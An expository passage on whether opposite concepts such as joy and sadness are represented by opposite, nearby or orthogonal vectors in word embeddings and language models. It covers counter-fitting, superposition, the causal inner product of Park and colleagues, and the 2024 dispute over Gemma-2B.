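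In language models too, cosines can miss differences in meaning that the embeddings encode. In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, trained probes did better than cosines. The cosines of token embeddings from Pythia, a family of open models, differed modestly between synonyms and antonyms, but this difference disappeared in the later layers. These cosines were for words on their own, without a sentence around them. *Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry* (2026) groups the token embeddings of models such as GPT-2 into clusters, looks for antonym pairs within the same cluster, and takes the main direction of their differences as a "polarity axis". This method relies on opposites being close together while still differing along a common direction.

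### Counter-fitting

Several methods push opposites apart after training. Counter-fitting, which Mrkšić and colleagues introduced, takes finished word vectors and two lists, one of synonym pairs and one of antonym pairs. It uses the distance *d* = 1 − cosine, which is 0 for vectors in the same direction, 1 at a right angle and 2 for opposite directions. The method then adjusts the vectors to reduce the sum of three penalties:

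- *Antonym repel* adds max(0, 1 − *d*) for each antonym pair. At a cosine of 0.69, "hot" and "cold" have a distance of 0.31 and a penalty of 0.69.
- *Synonym attract* adds *d* for each synonym pair, so it pulls synonyms together until they point the same way.
- *Vector space preservation* adds a penalty whenever two words that were neighbours in the original space move further apart. When a word moves, its old neighbours tend to move with it.

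Mrkšić and colleagues treated a right angle as the ideal minimum distance between antonyms, so their penalty for antonyms falls to zero there and stays at zero for wider angles. Their method therefore separates opposites without pushing them to point in opposite directions. *Antonym vs Synonym Distinction using InterlaCed Encoder NETworks (ICE-NET)* (Ali, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports that a 2015 method by Masataka Ono and colleagues did aim for 180 degrees. That target is awkward for words with several meanings. The opposite of "hot" is "cold" for water but "unattractive" for a person, and if both were exactly opposite to "hot", they would have to point in the same direction.

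Counter-fitting with about 12,800 antonym pairs and 31,800 synonym pairs took less than two minutes on a laptop. Afterwards the neighbours of "east" were "eastward", "eastern" and "easterly". On SimLex-999, a list of word pairs that people have rated for similarity, the rank correlation between the GloVe cosines and the ratings rose from 0.41 to 0.58. Using only antonyms from the WordNet dictionary raised it to 0.52. *Semantic Specialisation of Distributional Word Vector Spaces using Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Constraints* (2017) describes a successor, Attract-Repel, which also compares each pair with other words and moves the pair only if one of those words is currently a stronger match.

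### Sentences with opposite meanings

Text-embedding models, which turn a whole sentence or passage into one vector for use in search, have similar trouble with negation. In an example from *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025), gte-base-en-v1.5 gives a sentence about polar bears and obesity a cosine of 0.82 with a paraphrase and 0.94 with its negation. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reports a similar case for SONAR, an embedding model from Meta. Two long sentences about research grants, identical except that funding "may be available" in one and "may very well be available" in the other, had a cosine of 0.96. Negating one raised the cosine to 0.98.

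These are single examples, but *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (2025) found the same tendency across several models, including LLaMA-2 and OLMo. In every model, replacing a word with its antonym, or negating it, changed the angle between sentence vectors less than expected. The suggested explanation is that the sentences share almost all their other words. A different mechanism brings "hot" and "cold" together, so these results are weaker evidence about joy and sadness than the word vectors are. The models are also a few years old.

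Developers can train a newer embedding model to distinguish synonyms from antonyms, but they have to supply examples of the difference. Tosun and colleagues fine-tuned a model for Turkish on about 55,000 examples, using antonyms as "hard negatives", which are similar but wrong answers that training pushes away from the query. The model then ranked the right synonym first for 90% of test queries.

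### When interference helps

In the toy model of superposition, overlap between two features is a source of error. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) shows that overlap can also reduce error when the features have the statistics of real text.

They divided Wikipedia articles into chunks of 20 lines or paragraphs. Each chunk became a list of 10,000 ones and zeros, with one entry for each of the 10,000 most frequent words, excluding function words. An entry was 1 if its word occurred anywhere in the chunk. A network like the one in the toy model then compressed and rebuilt each list. Each rebuilt entry again picked up interference from the other words in the chunk, in proportion to the dot products between its word's vector and theirs.

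When "Christmas" was the only word in the input, the network reconstructed its value as about 0.2 instead of 1. In real chunks, "December" and "day" often occur with "Christmas", and their vectors have positive dot products with its vector, so they add much of the missing value. The other words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the test chunks that contained "Christmas". When "December" occurs without "Christmas", the negative bias and the ReLU keep the network from wrongly reconstructing "Christmas" as present.

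Sharing directions in this way also lets the network use shorter vectors. A network that stores 10,000 words separately and filters out the interference needs each vector to have a length of about 1, so the squared lengths add up to about 10,000. If it uses 200 dimensions to capture the main patterns of co-occurrence, the total is 200. Weight decay, a common training technique that penalises large weights, therefore favours the shared arrangement.

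The resulting vectors clustered by meaning. With 200 dimensions, there were distinct clusters for verbs, proper names and sports, among others. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions, but became stronger again when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay. Clusters also appeared in a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, although its task was to list the words that had already occurred rather than to predict the next one.

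In the toy model, features that occurred together ended up at right angles when there was room. Prieto and colleagues attribute the difference to the toy data, which had no small set of patterns that summarised all the features, so giving correlated features a shared direction made them indistinguishable. In real text, a limited number of topics explains much of the co-occurrence between words.

The number of dimensions matters too. In a smaller experiment, they generated data for twelve features arranged like the months of the year, where neighbouring months often occur together, and trained networks of different sizes:

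| Dimensions for twelve features | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 6 | A circle, with neighbouring months close together |
| 6 to 10 | Pairs in opposite directions |
| 12 | All at right angles |

The same data produced nearby, opposite and orthogonal vectors, depending only on how much room the network had. Prieto and colleagues have no general rule for predicting which arrangement a network will use, and a language model may use different arrangements for different words. They also found that the network placed words in the right cluster even when it could hardly rebuild them. Two words can therefore be close because a network has stored their common topic and little else about them.

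### Do joy and sadness occur together?

If "joy" and "sadness" occur in the same passages more often than chance, there is pressure against giving them opposite directions, because a negative dot product would make each word weaken the other's signal in the passages that contain both.

There is reason to think that "joy" and "sadness" often appear together. Scheible and colleagues cite Charles and Miller's finding that opposites such as "big" and "little" occur in the same sentence more often than expected by chance, for instance in contrasts of the form "either X or Y". "From joy to sadness" is an equally natural phrase. But the finding is about adjectives of size, so it makes the same pattern plausible for "joy" and "sadness" without establishing it.

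Whether two words occur together more often than chance also depends on which passages are counted. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 passages are about emotions, and that "joy" occurs in 40 of these, "sadness" in 40, and both in 10. Neither word occurs in the other 900. Across all 1,000 passages, we would expect to find both words in 1.6 passages by chance, so they occur together about six times as often as expected. Among the 100 emotional passages, we would expect to find both in 16, so they occur together *less* often than expected. The first comparison favours nearby vectors, and the second favours opposite ones.

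The sentence "There was no joy in his voice, only sadness" contains both words but expresses only sadness. The argument from co-occurrence therefore applies more directly to word vectors than to concept vectors that researchers compute from happy and sad stories.

### A hierarchy from word counts

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, derive a whole arrangement of vectors from how often words occur together. They start from a close relative of PMI. If two words occur together *r* times as often as chance, its value is

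*M* = 2(*r* − 1) / (*r* + 1)

This is 0.67 for words that occur together twice as often as chance, 0 for exactly chance and −0.67 for half as often. In an idealised version of word2vec with enough dimensions, the dot product of two word vectors equals *M*. The cosine between "joy" and "sadness" would then be positive if the two words occur together more often than chance and negative if they do so less often. Real word vectors have fewer dimensions and only approximate this.

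Nava and Wyart then use WordNet, which arranges nouns in a tree of "is a" relations (a bird is an animal, and an animal is an organism). They found that *M* is positive for words close together in the tree and falls roughly exponentially with the number of steps between them. From this they prove that the strongest patterns in the vectors follow the tree from the top down. The first pattern has the same sign for every word. The next gives plants and animals opposite signs, and later ones separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. So two words can have opposite signs along one direction without being opposites in any ordinary sense.

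These patterns appeared in word2vec vectors and in the unembedding vectors of Gemma-2B, the model at the centre of the 2024 dispute over joy and sadness. Both sets of vectors matched the predictions much better than vectors with shuffled labels did. The theory covers only word2vec and similar methods, and does not explain how training a language model produces the same patterns.

The predicted closeness is modest. On the curve Nava and Wyart fitted, the cosine between two words *k* steps apart in the tree is *e*^(−1.235*k*). "Bird" and "fish" are two steps apart, so their cosine would be about 0.08, compared with less than 0.01 for "bird" and "flower". If joy and sadness were sister concepts under "emotion" and followed the same curve, the angle between them would be only slightly smaller than a right angle. A much higher cosine would require another cause, such as the tendency of opposites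 to occur together in contrasts.

### What closeness is good for

Whether opposites should be close depends on the task. Someone who searches for "is coffee good for you" also wants the pages that argue it is bad for you, so search works better when pages on both sides are near the query. Mrkšić and colleagues likewise call their new vectors an improvement only for judging similarity, and do not expect them to be better at judging whether words are related.

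For other tasks, closeness causes mistakes. A restaurant booking system that treats "cheap" and "expensive" as near-synonyms will recommend the wrong places. Counter-fitting raised such a system's score only slightly, from 72.5 to 73.4 for restaurants and from 60.9 to 62.8 for tourist information. The gain can be larger when classifying opinions. When Samenko and colleagues added their new vectors to the original ones, the accuracy of a classifier for positive and negative book reviews rose from 69% to 77%. A grader that relies on cosine similarity could also accept the opposite of the right answer, because an embedding model in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (2025) rated a correct answer and its negation as highly similar.

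Predicting the next word does not require opposites to point in very different directions. The relative odds of two words depend on the context vector and the difference between the words' unembedding vectors, which can be large even when the angle between them is small. If both unembedding vectors have a length of 10 and their cosine similarity is 0.9, their difference has a length of about 4.5. A context vector of length 1 in the direction of that difference would make one word almost 90 times as likely as the other.

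## The case for right angles

The arguments for opposite and for nearby directions both rely on angles measured with the ordinary dot product, which training gives no special status. Park and colleagues replace it with the causal inner product, under which concepts that can vary independently are at right angles. Their theory predicts many right angles, but few between joy and sadness themselves.

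### Training leaves the angles open

A model's predictions depend on its vectors only through the dot products λ(x) · γ(y) between contexts and words. Take any invertible matrix *A*. Multiply every unembedding vector by *A*, and every context vector by the inverse of *A*'s transpose:

γ(y) → *A*γ(y),  λ(x) → *A*⁻ᵀλ(x)

The two changes cancel in every dot product, so every logit and every probability stays the same. The angles between words do not.

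In the example below, *A* doubles the second entry of each unembedding vector, and its inverse transpose halves the second entry of each context vector.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "joy" | (1, 0.5) | (1, 1) |
| "sadness" | (−1, 0.5) | (−1, 1) |
| A context | (2, 2) | (2, 1) |
| Logit of "joy" | 3 | 3 |
| Logit of "sadness" | −1 | −1 |
| Cosine between the two words | −0.6 | 0 |

The angle has changed from 127 degrees to a right angle, but the model behaves exactly as before. Doubling the second entry again would give a cosine of 0.6. The opening section used these same three pairs of vectors to illustrate different amounts of "emotion in general", and all three could belong to models that make identical predictions.

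Multiplying by a suitable matrix *A* can change any angle strictly between 0 and 180 degrees into any other in that range, but if the vector for sadness is exactly minus the vector for joy, it remains so. Even then, the angle depends on the origin, which training also does not determine.

### Concepts that vary freely

To choose among the possible measures, Park and colleagues (2023) first define a concept as a factor that influences the next word and that one could change on its own. Each concept is a contrast between two values in a fixed order, such as male-to-female, and is defined by pairs of words such as "man" and "woman" or "king" and "queen". Its vector is the direction that the differences within these pairs have in common. On this account, joy and sadness would be the two values of one concept with one direction, so the question of an angle between them would not arise.

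The angle studied in the 2023 paper is between two different contrasts. Two concepts *W* and *Z* are causally separable if there is an output *Y*(*W* = *w*, *Z* = *z*) for every combination of their values. English-to-French and male-to-female are causally separable, with "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" as the four outputs. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because a word cannot change from English to both French and Russian at once.

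Steering a model towards one concept should not change a separable concept. Suppose that adding a vector *u* to the context embedding makes female words more likely than their male counterparts. Let *v* be the difference between the unembedding vectors of "roi" and "king". Adding *c* times *u* to the context embedding changes the log-odds of "roi" against "king" by *c* (*u* · *v*), so *u* · *v* must be zero if steering towards female words is not to affect the choice of language.

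This zero is the dot product of a context vector and a difference of unembedding vectors, so it doesn't depend on the choice of *A*. It describes how the model behaves. But *u* and *v* belong to different spaces, so the zero does not yet give an angle between gender and language in either space.

### The causal inner product

An inner product is a rule for multiplying two vectors to get a number, from which lengths and angles follow. Any symmetric, positive definite matrix *M* supplies one:

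⟨*a*, *b*⟩ = *a*ᵀ*M b*

The ordinary dot product is the case where *M* is the identity matrix. A causal inner product gives zero for the unembedding directions of every pair of causally separable concepts. Park and colleagues prove that, if there are enough separable concepts to span the space, multiplying a concept's unembedding direction by the causal inner product's *M* produces the context vector that steers the same concept. This unifies the two spaces, so a single vector both detects a concept and steers it.

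*M* must therefore put separable concepts at right angles, but there may be no single matrix that does this for every pair. A space of *d* dimensions can hold at most *d* vectors that are all exactly orthogonal to one another, so a model with more mutually separable concepts than dimensions can meet the condition only approximately.

A related argument for image models also derives right angles from the free combination of concepts. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) derives that, when concepts occur in every combination, changing one of them shifts the representation by the same vector whatever the other concepts are, and that this vector is orthogonal to the shifts for all the others.

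### Estimating it from the vocabulary

Finding *M* directly would require the vectors of thousands of concepts. Park and colleagues use a shortcut, which assumes that knowing the value of one concept in a randomly chosen word barely helps predict the value of a separable concept. For instance, knowing that a word is French doesn't help predict whether it refers to a man or a woman. The assumption applies to a vocabulary in which every word counts once. It could easily fail in running text, since French texts might happen to be mostly about men.

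Under this assumption, they can use the inverse of the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors:

*M* = Cov(γ)⁻¹

Using this inner product is equivalent to whitening the unembedding vectors and then taking ordinary dot products.

A vocabulary of four words shows how it works. Put "king" at (0, 0), "queen" at (2, 0), "roi" at (1, 1) and "reine" at (3, 1). The gender direction is (2, 0) and the language direction is (1, 1), so their ordinary cosine is 0.71. The covariance matrix and its inverse are

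Cov(γ) = [1.25, 0.25; 0.25, 0.25],  *M* = [1, −1; −1, 5]

where a semicolon separates the rows. Multiplying (1, 1) by *M* gives (0, 4), and its dot product with (2, 0) is zero. The 45-degree angle has become a right angle because all four combinations are equally common. If "reine" were missing from the vocabulary, gender and language would be correlated, and the same calculation would give a cosine of 0.5.

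The theory does not fully determine *M*. In a space of *d* dimensions, *M* has *d*(*d* − 1)/2 + *d* adjustable numbers, but the right angles impose only *d*(*d* − 1)/2 conditions. The remaining *d* numbers set the relative scale of the separable directions, and Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing these numbers. The inverse covariance is the simplest option.

This freedom matters for joy and sadness. Suppose the first entry of a vector stands for valence and the second for whether a word names an emotion. The two are plausibly separable, since "gift", "burden", "joy" and "sadness" supply all four combinations. Any inner product of the form

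⟨*a*, *b*⟩ = *a*₁*b*₁ + *m a*₂*b*₂

keeps them at right angles, whatever positive number *m* is. But with joy at (1, 0.5) and sadness at (−1, 0.5), their cosine is −0.6 for *m* = 1, 0 for *m* = 4 and 0.6 for *m* = 16. A causal inner product fixes the angle between valence and emotionality while leaving the angle between joy and sadness open. The inverse covariance does settle it, by scaling each direction according to how widely the whole vocabulary spreads along it. Most of that vocabulary has nothing to do with emotions.

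### Twenty-seven concepts in LLaMA-2

In the LLaMA-2 test, word pairs for most of the 27 concepts shared a common direction. Park and colleagues then used the inverse covariance to compute the inner products between these directions for all 27 concepts, and most were close to zero. The exceptions formed blocks of related concepts, with ten kinds of verb change in one block and four pairs of languages in another. Capitalisation overlapped with three of the language pairs but not with French-to-Spanish, perhaps because French and Spanish capitalise words in similar ways while German capitalises every noun.

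Several of the 27 concepts involve opposites or something close to them:

| Concept | Example | Word pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Adjective to its "un-" form | able, unable | 5 |
| Small to big | brief, long | 20 |
| Male to female | actor, actress | 11 |

Each of these is a single contrast, so the experiment gives one direction from small to big but doesn't measure the angle between "small" and "big". All three passed the test for a common direction. This is evidence that opposites of size have a contrast direction, and it makes one for joy and sadness more plausible, but none of the 27 concepts is about emotion. Park and colleagues also plotted absolute values, so concepts that point in opposite directions look the same as concepts that point in the same direction.

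The missing signs matter for concepts that share a value. If English, French, German and Spanish were four points at equal distances from one another, English-to-French would have a cosine of −0.5 with French-to-German, because one ends where the other begins, and a cosine of 0 with German-to-Spanish, with which it shares no language. The LLaMA-2 results fit this pattern, except that the sign is hidden. English-to-French had a high inner product with French-to-German and French-to-Spanish, and an inner product of almost zero with German-to-Spanish.

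The ordinary dot product missed that pattern. It also gave many concepts a high similarity to frequent-to-infrequent, a concept they should be separable from. That concept contrasts common words with rarer synonyms, such as "bad" with "terrible". Otherwise the dot product worked surprisingly well in LLaMA-2, where most separable concepts were nearly orthogonal even without the correction. In Gemma-2B, it did not capture the relations between the concepts at all, but the inverse covariance did. Park and colleagues suggest that this is because Gemma uses the same vectors to read and predict tokens, which may make the origin meaningful.

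The right angles are partly a matter of choice, so steering the model is a more independent test of them. Park and colleagues multiplied the male-to-female direction by *M* and added the result to the vector for contexts such as "Long live the", which LLaMA-2 would normally complete with "king". At a strength of 0.2, "queen" became the most likely next word, and at 0.3 "king" was no longer among the top five. In their main test, the same vector raised the odds of "queen" against "king" but left the odds of "King" against "king" unchanged, as it should if gender and capitalisation are separable. So the right angles correspond to something in the model's behaviour, at least for concepts of this kind.

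### From contrasts to single features

Many concepts have no natural opposite. For example, no word differs from "dog" only in not being an animal. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) therefore extends the theory to single features, such as whether a word refers to an animal. With this extension, joy and sadness can each have a vector, so the angle between them is defined.

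The 2025 paper also tightens the requirement on steering. Steering towards "animal" must make animal words more likely without changing the odds between any two animal words, or between any two words that are not animals. If "dog" had a larger dot product with the animal vector than "cat", steering towards "animal" would also favour dogs over cats, so the vector would represent something more than "animal". From this the paper proves that, with a suitable origin, the vector *ℓ* for a feature satisfies

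- *ℓ* · *g*(*y*) = *b* for every word *y* with the feature, where *b* is positive,
- *ℓ* · *g*(*y*) = 0 for every other word,

where *g*(*y*) is the word's unembedding vector after the transformation. The length of *ℓ* is then set so that its square equals *b*. A contrast is the difference between two such vectors, so the joy-to-sadness direction is the sadness vector minus the joy vector.

Applied to sadness, the rule gives "sad" and "miserable" the same positive value and gives both "joyful" and "table" zero. On a signed scale, "joyful" would instead have a negative value, and making a text sadder would lower the odds of "joyful" relative to "table". The definition rules this out because neither word expresses sadness, so the odds between them must not change. If the joy vector points roughly the same way as the joyful words, the sadness vector will be roughly at a right angle to it.

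This demand is open to dispute. Someone who thinks sadness is partly the absence of joy will say that a good sadness vector *should* make "joyful" less likely relative to "table". The definition rules this out by requiring the vector to represent sadness and nothing else. A model's vectors may or may not meet that requirement, so the definition still makes a testable prediction.

In practice, Park and colleagues expect the values to scatter around *b* and zero. They estimate a feature's vector from the words that have the feature, looking for a direction along which those words have similar, large values. They rely on subtracting the average unembedding vector to put a typical word near zero. They don't use a list of words without the feature, so nothing pushes "joyful" in particular towards zero when the feature is sadness.

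The experiment on Gemma-2B used 593 groups of nouns and 364 groups of verbs from WordNet, each with at least 50 words in the model's vocabulary. Each group's vector was estimated from 70% of its words and tested on the rest. On a scale where the theory predicts 1 for members and 0 for other words, the held-out members of most groups averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. When the unembedding vectors were shuffled among the words, the held-out members also fell to about 0, so the result depends on what the words mean. However, most random words are unrelated to a given feature, as "table" is to joy, so their near-zero average doesn't show that the feature's opposites also score zero.

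### Hierarchies

The same requirement on steering produces further right angles. Making a text more likely to mention an animal should not change the odds between mammals and birds, so the animal vector should be orthogonal to the mammal-to-bird contrast. A concept is subordinate to another if all its words are also words for the other, as every word for a mammal is a word for an animal. Writing *ℓ* with a subscript for each feature vector, the paper proves four statements under the causal inner product:

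| Statement | Example |
|---|---|
| A feature is orthogonal to what a subordinate feature adds to it | *ℓ*(animal) ⊥ *ℓ*(mammal) − *ℓ*(animal) |
| A feature is orthogonal to a contrast within it | *ℓ*(animal) ⊥ *ℓ*(bird) − *ℓ*(mammal) |
| A contrast is orthogonal to a contrast within one of its values | *ℓ*(animal) − *ℓ*(plant) ⊥ *ℓ*(bird) − *ℓ*(mammal) |
| Successive steps down the hierarchy are orthogonal | *ℓ*(animal) − *ℓ*(organism) ⊥ *ℓ*(mammal) − *ℓ*(animal) |

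The first statement follows from the values of *ℓ*(mammal) − *ℓ*(animal) on different words. This difference takes one constant value on mammals, another on all other animals, and zero on words for anything else. It therefore contrasts mammals with other animals, and steering towards "animal" must not change this contrast.

If joy and sadness are both subordinate to emotion, then by the second statement the emotion vector is orthogonal to the joy-to-sadness contrast. What they share is at a right angle to how they differ, as the vertical axis was to joy minus sadness in the opening section's two-dimensional example. The four statements do not include a claim that joy is orthogonal to sadness.

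In fact, Park and colleagues predict that features with a common parent should have a substantial positive cosine. The mammal vector is the animal vector plus something orthogonal to it, and so is the bird vector, so they share the animal vector. This seems to conflict with the earlier conclusion that joy and sadness should be nearly orthogonal. A small example with three dimensions shows that both can hold. Let the emotion vector be (1, 0, 0), the joy vector (1, 1, 0) and the sadness vector (1, 0, 1). The requirements on the values then determine where the words must be:

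| Word | Vector | Emotion | Joy | Sadness | Sadness minus joy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "joyful" | (1, 1, −1) | 1 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| "sad" | (1, −1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| "angry" | (1, −1, −1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "table" | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every feature has a constant positive value on its own words and zero on the others, as the theory requires. The sadness vector is at an exact right angle to the word "joyful". But the joy and sadness vectors have a cosine of 0.5, an angle of 60 degrees, while the words "joyful" and "sad" have a cosine of −0.33, an angle of about 109 degrees. The angle between joy and sadness in a single model can therefore be acute, right or obtuse, depending on whether one compares two feature vectors, a feature vector with a word, or two words.

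With other numbers, the two feature vectors can also be orthogonal. If "joyful" is at (1, 0), "sad" at (0, 1) and "table" at the origin, the joy and sadness vectors equal the vectors for "joyful" and "sad" and are at right angles, and the emotion vector is (0.5, 0.5). The definition guarantees a right angle only between a feature vector and the words without that feature. How close two feature vectors are to a right angle depends on how much of each comes from their common parent. If the parts specific to joy and to sadness are orthogonal to each other, the cosine is the squared length of the emotion vector divided by the product of the lengths of the joy and sadness vectors. In a later reply to critics, Park gave a cosine of 0.22 for joy and sadness in Gemma-2B, which is an angle of 77 degrees.

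The WordNet experiment supports the theory's main predictions about hierarchies. For most nouns, the cosine between a parent's vector and the difference between the child's and parent's vectors was close to zero, but not when Park and colleagues subtracted the mean without whitening. Features close together in the hierarchy also had higher cosines with each other. However, Lee and colleagues note that critics weakened such claims by showing that even random concepts can be nearly orthogonal in high-dimensional spaces.

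Steering also gave the expected averages. Adding the plant-to-animal contrast raised the log-odds of animal words against plant words by 5.1 on average, and changed the log-odds between mammals and reptiles by only −0.06. But the second change varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.2, so for a typical mammal and reptile, steering towards "animal" shifted the odds by a factor of about three in one direction or the other.

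### Three or more values

The 2025 paper represents a category with several values, such as mammal, bird, fish and reptile, by the shape whose corners are the values' vectors. It proves that *k* values form a simplex with *k* corners if the values exclude one another and the model can assign them any probabilities. Two values then form a line segment, three form a triangle, and four form a tetrahedron.

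For joy and sadness alone, the theorem only requires that the two vectors differ. It becomes more interesting when "calm" joins them. Suppose that the model stores the words "miserable", "calm" and "joyful" at −1, 0 and 1 on a single line. A context can then give them logits of −*t*, 0 and *t*, apart from a constant that cancels. The probability of "calm" among the three is

P(calm) = 1 / (1 + e^*t* + e^(−*t*))

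The probability of "calm" is never more than one third, so the model could never predict that someone is probably calm. To make that prediction possible, the model has to move "calm" off the line, so that the three words form a triangle. The theorem is therefore an argument against putting emotions on a single scale with neutral in the middle. It is a weak argument against mostly opposite directions, because the triangle can have unequal sides and "calm" can be only slightly off the line.

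*Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, a 2026 paper, describes other research that found simplices. In networks trained to sort inputs into categories, the last-layer representations of the categories converge on the corners of a simplex, an effect known as neural collapse. Later theoretical work found a similar structure in next-word prediction. When a simplex with *k* corners has equal sides and is centred at the origin, the cosine between any two corners is −1/(*k* − 1), the lower limit already given for mutually exclusive concepts. For a hundred categories, the cosine is about −0.01, so any two categories are almost at right angles.

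### Are joy and sadness causally separable?

The strongest reason to expect a right angle between joy and sadness themselves would be that the two are causally separable. Treat each as a concept with the values "present" and "absent". The definition then asks for outputs with all four combinations:

| | Sadness absent | Sadness present |
|---|---|---|
| Joy absent | "table" | "sad" |
| Joy present | "joyful" | "bittersweet"? |

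Three cells are easy to fill. English has few candidates for the fourth, such as "bittersweet" and perhaps "wistful", and it is debatable whether these express full joy and full sadness. The definition also requires matched sets of words that differ only in the concepts at issue, such as "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". It is hard to name a word that adds joy to "table" without changing the rest of its meaning. By the 2023 definition, joy and sadness therefore look much more like French and Russian than like French and female.

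Joy and sadness often go together in context. Both words are likely after "She had never felt such", and a long text can describe mixed feelings at a graduation. This doesn't make joy and sadness causally separable, because causal separability concerns the values a single output can have, and a context that favours both words still leads to only one of them. Such a context isn't evidence for a right angle either, because, like mixed feelings, it rules out only exactly opposite vectors.

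A near-right angle could nevertheless appear without separability. Return to the vocabulary in which "reine" was missing, and replace the remaining three words with "table", "joyful" and "sad". Under the inverse covariance, the direction from "table" to "joyful" has a cosine of 0.5 with the direction from "table" to "sad". That holds if all three are equally common. If a fraction *p* of the words are joyful, another *p* are sad and the rest are like "table", the cosine is

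*p* / (1 − *p*)

With one joyful and one sad word in every hundred, this is about 0.01. Joy and sadness still exclude each other, but both are so rare that knowing a word is not joyful gives almost no information about whether it is sad. The assumption behind the estimate then holds almost perfectly, even though the two concepts are not separable. Real vocabularies have far more structure than this example, and the positive cosines between related features in Gemma-2B show that rarity is not the only influence.

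Inferring separability from a right angle is therefore risky. *When Language Representations Interact*, a 2026 paper that applies the causal inner product to pairs of languages, treats values near zero as a sign that two concepts are approximately separable, but the definition only supports inferring zero from separability.

The theory also covers only the model's final layer, because it depends on how the softmax there links context vectors to unembedding vectors. Park and colleagues describe the geometry of earlier layers as an open question. Researchers who compute joy and sadness vectors from stories usually take activations from those earlier layers, where there is no established way to find a causal inner product.

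## The 2024 test of joy and sadness in Gemma-2B

In 2024, Park and colleagues extended their theory to hierarchies in a paper that won the best paper award at a workshop on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. Two posts on the forum LessWrong then disputed its main results. *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* applied the paper's code to lists of emotion words and nonsense categories, and a longer version, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, added a test with untrained vectors and a mathematical argument. The critics reported right angles and simplices everywhere, including a right angle between joy and sadness. They concluded that the geometry came from the whitening and the large number of dimensions, and had little to do with what the model had learned.

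### What the critics plotted

The critics asked ChatGPT for words in six categories of emotion: joy, sadness, anger, fear, surprise and disgust. The joy list includes "mirth", "bliss" and "relief", and the sadness list includes "dejection", "anguish" and "nostalgia". They also asked for five nonsense categories of about a hundred unrelated words each. One of these, "Random 1", contains "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine".

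They then drew the same two kinds of picture as the paper. One projects Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions onto a plane defined by two concept vectors, such as animal and mammal, and shows where each word falls. The other shows several categories at once in three dimensions.

| Words | View | What the critics reported |
|---|---|---|
| All emotion words | Plane of emotion and sadness | Same pattern as animal and mammal |
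| Joy and sadness words | Plane of emotion and sadness | Joy words near zero on the sadness axis |
| Nonsense words | Plane of all nonsense and "random 1" | Same pattern again |
| Nonsense categories | Three dimensions | A simplex, as for animals |
| Animal words with untrained vectors | Both views | Right angles and simplices |

The right angle between the axes of a plane is uninformative because the code produces it for any pair of concepts. A commenter who read the code noticed that it subtracts from the mammal vector the part that lies along the animal vector, which makes the two axes perpendicular. Only the positions of the words could be informative, and these are partly guaranteed too, because the mammal words help define both axes and so are bound to score high on both. The same commenter asked why anyone would expect the nonsense plot to look different.

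Park and colleagues could have avoided this circularity by holding some words back, but they used every available word to compute the vectors for their own versions of these pictures. The critics were therefore right that the pictures are weak evidence for the theory. The nonsense plots depend on the same circularity, so they do little to undermine the paper's other experiments, some of which did hold words back.

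The plot of joy and sadness words is more informative, because the joy words weren't used to compute the sadness vector. In describing the plot, the critics wrote in their first post that the *vectors* for joy and sadness should be anti-aligned, and in their second that individual joy *words* should cluster at a negative value on the sadness axis. Park and colleagues' definition requires joy words to score zero on that axis, but after centring, an average word also scores zero. The plot is evidence against a strong opposition between the sadness vector and the joy words, but it can't show whether "joyful" is related to the sadness vector any differently than "table" is.

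### The missing joy vector

Kiho Park, the paper's first author, replied in a comment. The critics had captioned their plot as showing a right angle between sadness and (sadness − joy). Park pointed out that they had computed vectors only for sadness and for all emotions, so the plot contained no information about a joy vector. He then computed one from the critics' own word lists:

- cos(sadness, joy) = 0.2246
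- cos(sadness, sadness − joy) = 0.6818

The caption also described a different right angle from the one in the critics' objection. Write *s* for the sadness vector and *j* for the joy vector. If *s* and *j* are at right angles, then *s* · *j* = 0, and

*s* · (*s* − *j*) = |*s*|² − *s* · *j* = |*s*|²

which is greater than zero. So if sadness is orthogonal to joy, it cannot also be orthogonal to sadness minus joy. The right angle in the caption is the one that the theory predicts between a feature and what a subordinate feature adds to it. It would apply here only if joy were a kind of sadness.

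Some reference values help in reading Park's two numbers. If the vectors have equal lengths and their cosine is *c*, the cosine between *s* and *s* − *j* is √((1 − *c*)/2):

| Angle between sadness and joy | cos(*s*, *j*) | cos(*s*, *s* − *j*), equal lengths |
|---|---|---|
| 180° (opposite) | −1 | 1 |
| 120° | −0.5 | 0.866 |
| 90° (orthogonal) | 0 | 0.707 |
| 77° (Park's value) | 0.2246 | 0.623 |
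| 60° | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Park's second number is 0.6818 and not 0.623, so the lengths must differ. The origin and the tips of the two vectors form a triangle. Its angle at the origin is 77.0°, and the second cosine gives an angle of 47.0° at the tip of the sadness vector, which leaves 56.0° at the tip of the joy vector. By the law of sines,

|*j*| / |*s*| = sin 47.0° / sin 56.0° ≈ 0.88

The joy vector is therefore about 12% shorter than the sadness vector. We can infer little about joy from this, because the length depends on both the number of words in the list and how similar they are.

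The two numbers also give a rough estimate of where the joy words should lie on the sadness axis. On a scale where sad words average 1, the joy vector scores 0.88 × 0.2246, or about 0.2. Park and colleagues say their vectors are similar to simple averages of the words, so the joy words should also average around 0.2. That is close enough to look like zero in a scatter plot. The score is slightly positive, so the critics were right that the method found no opposition between joy and sadness, though the angle was not quite a right angle.

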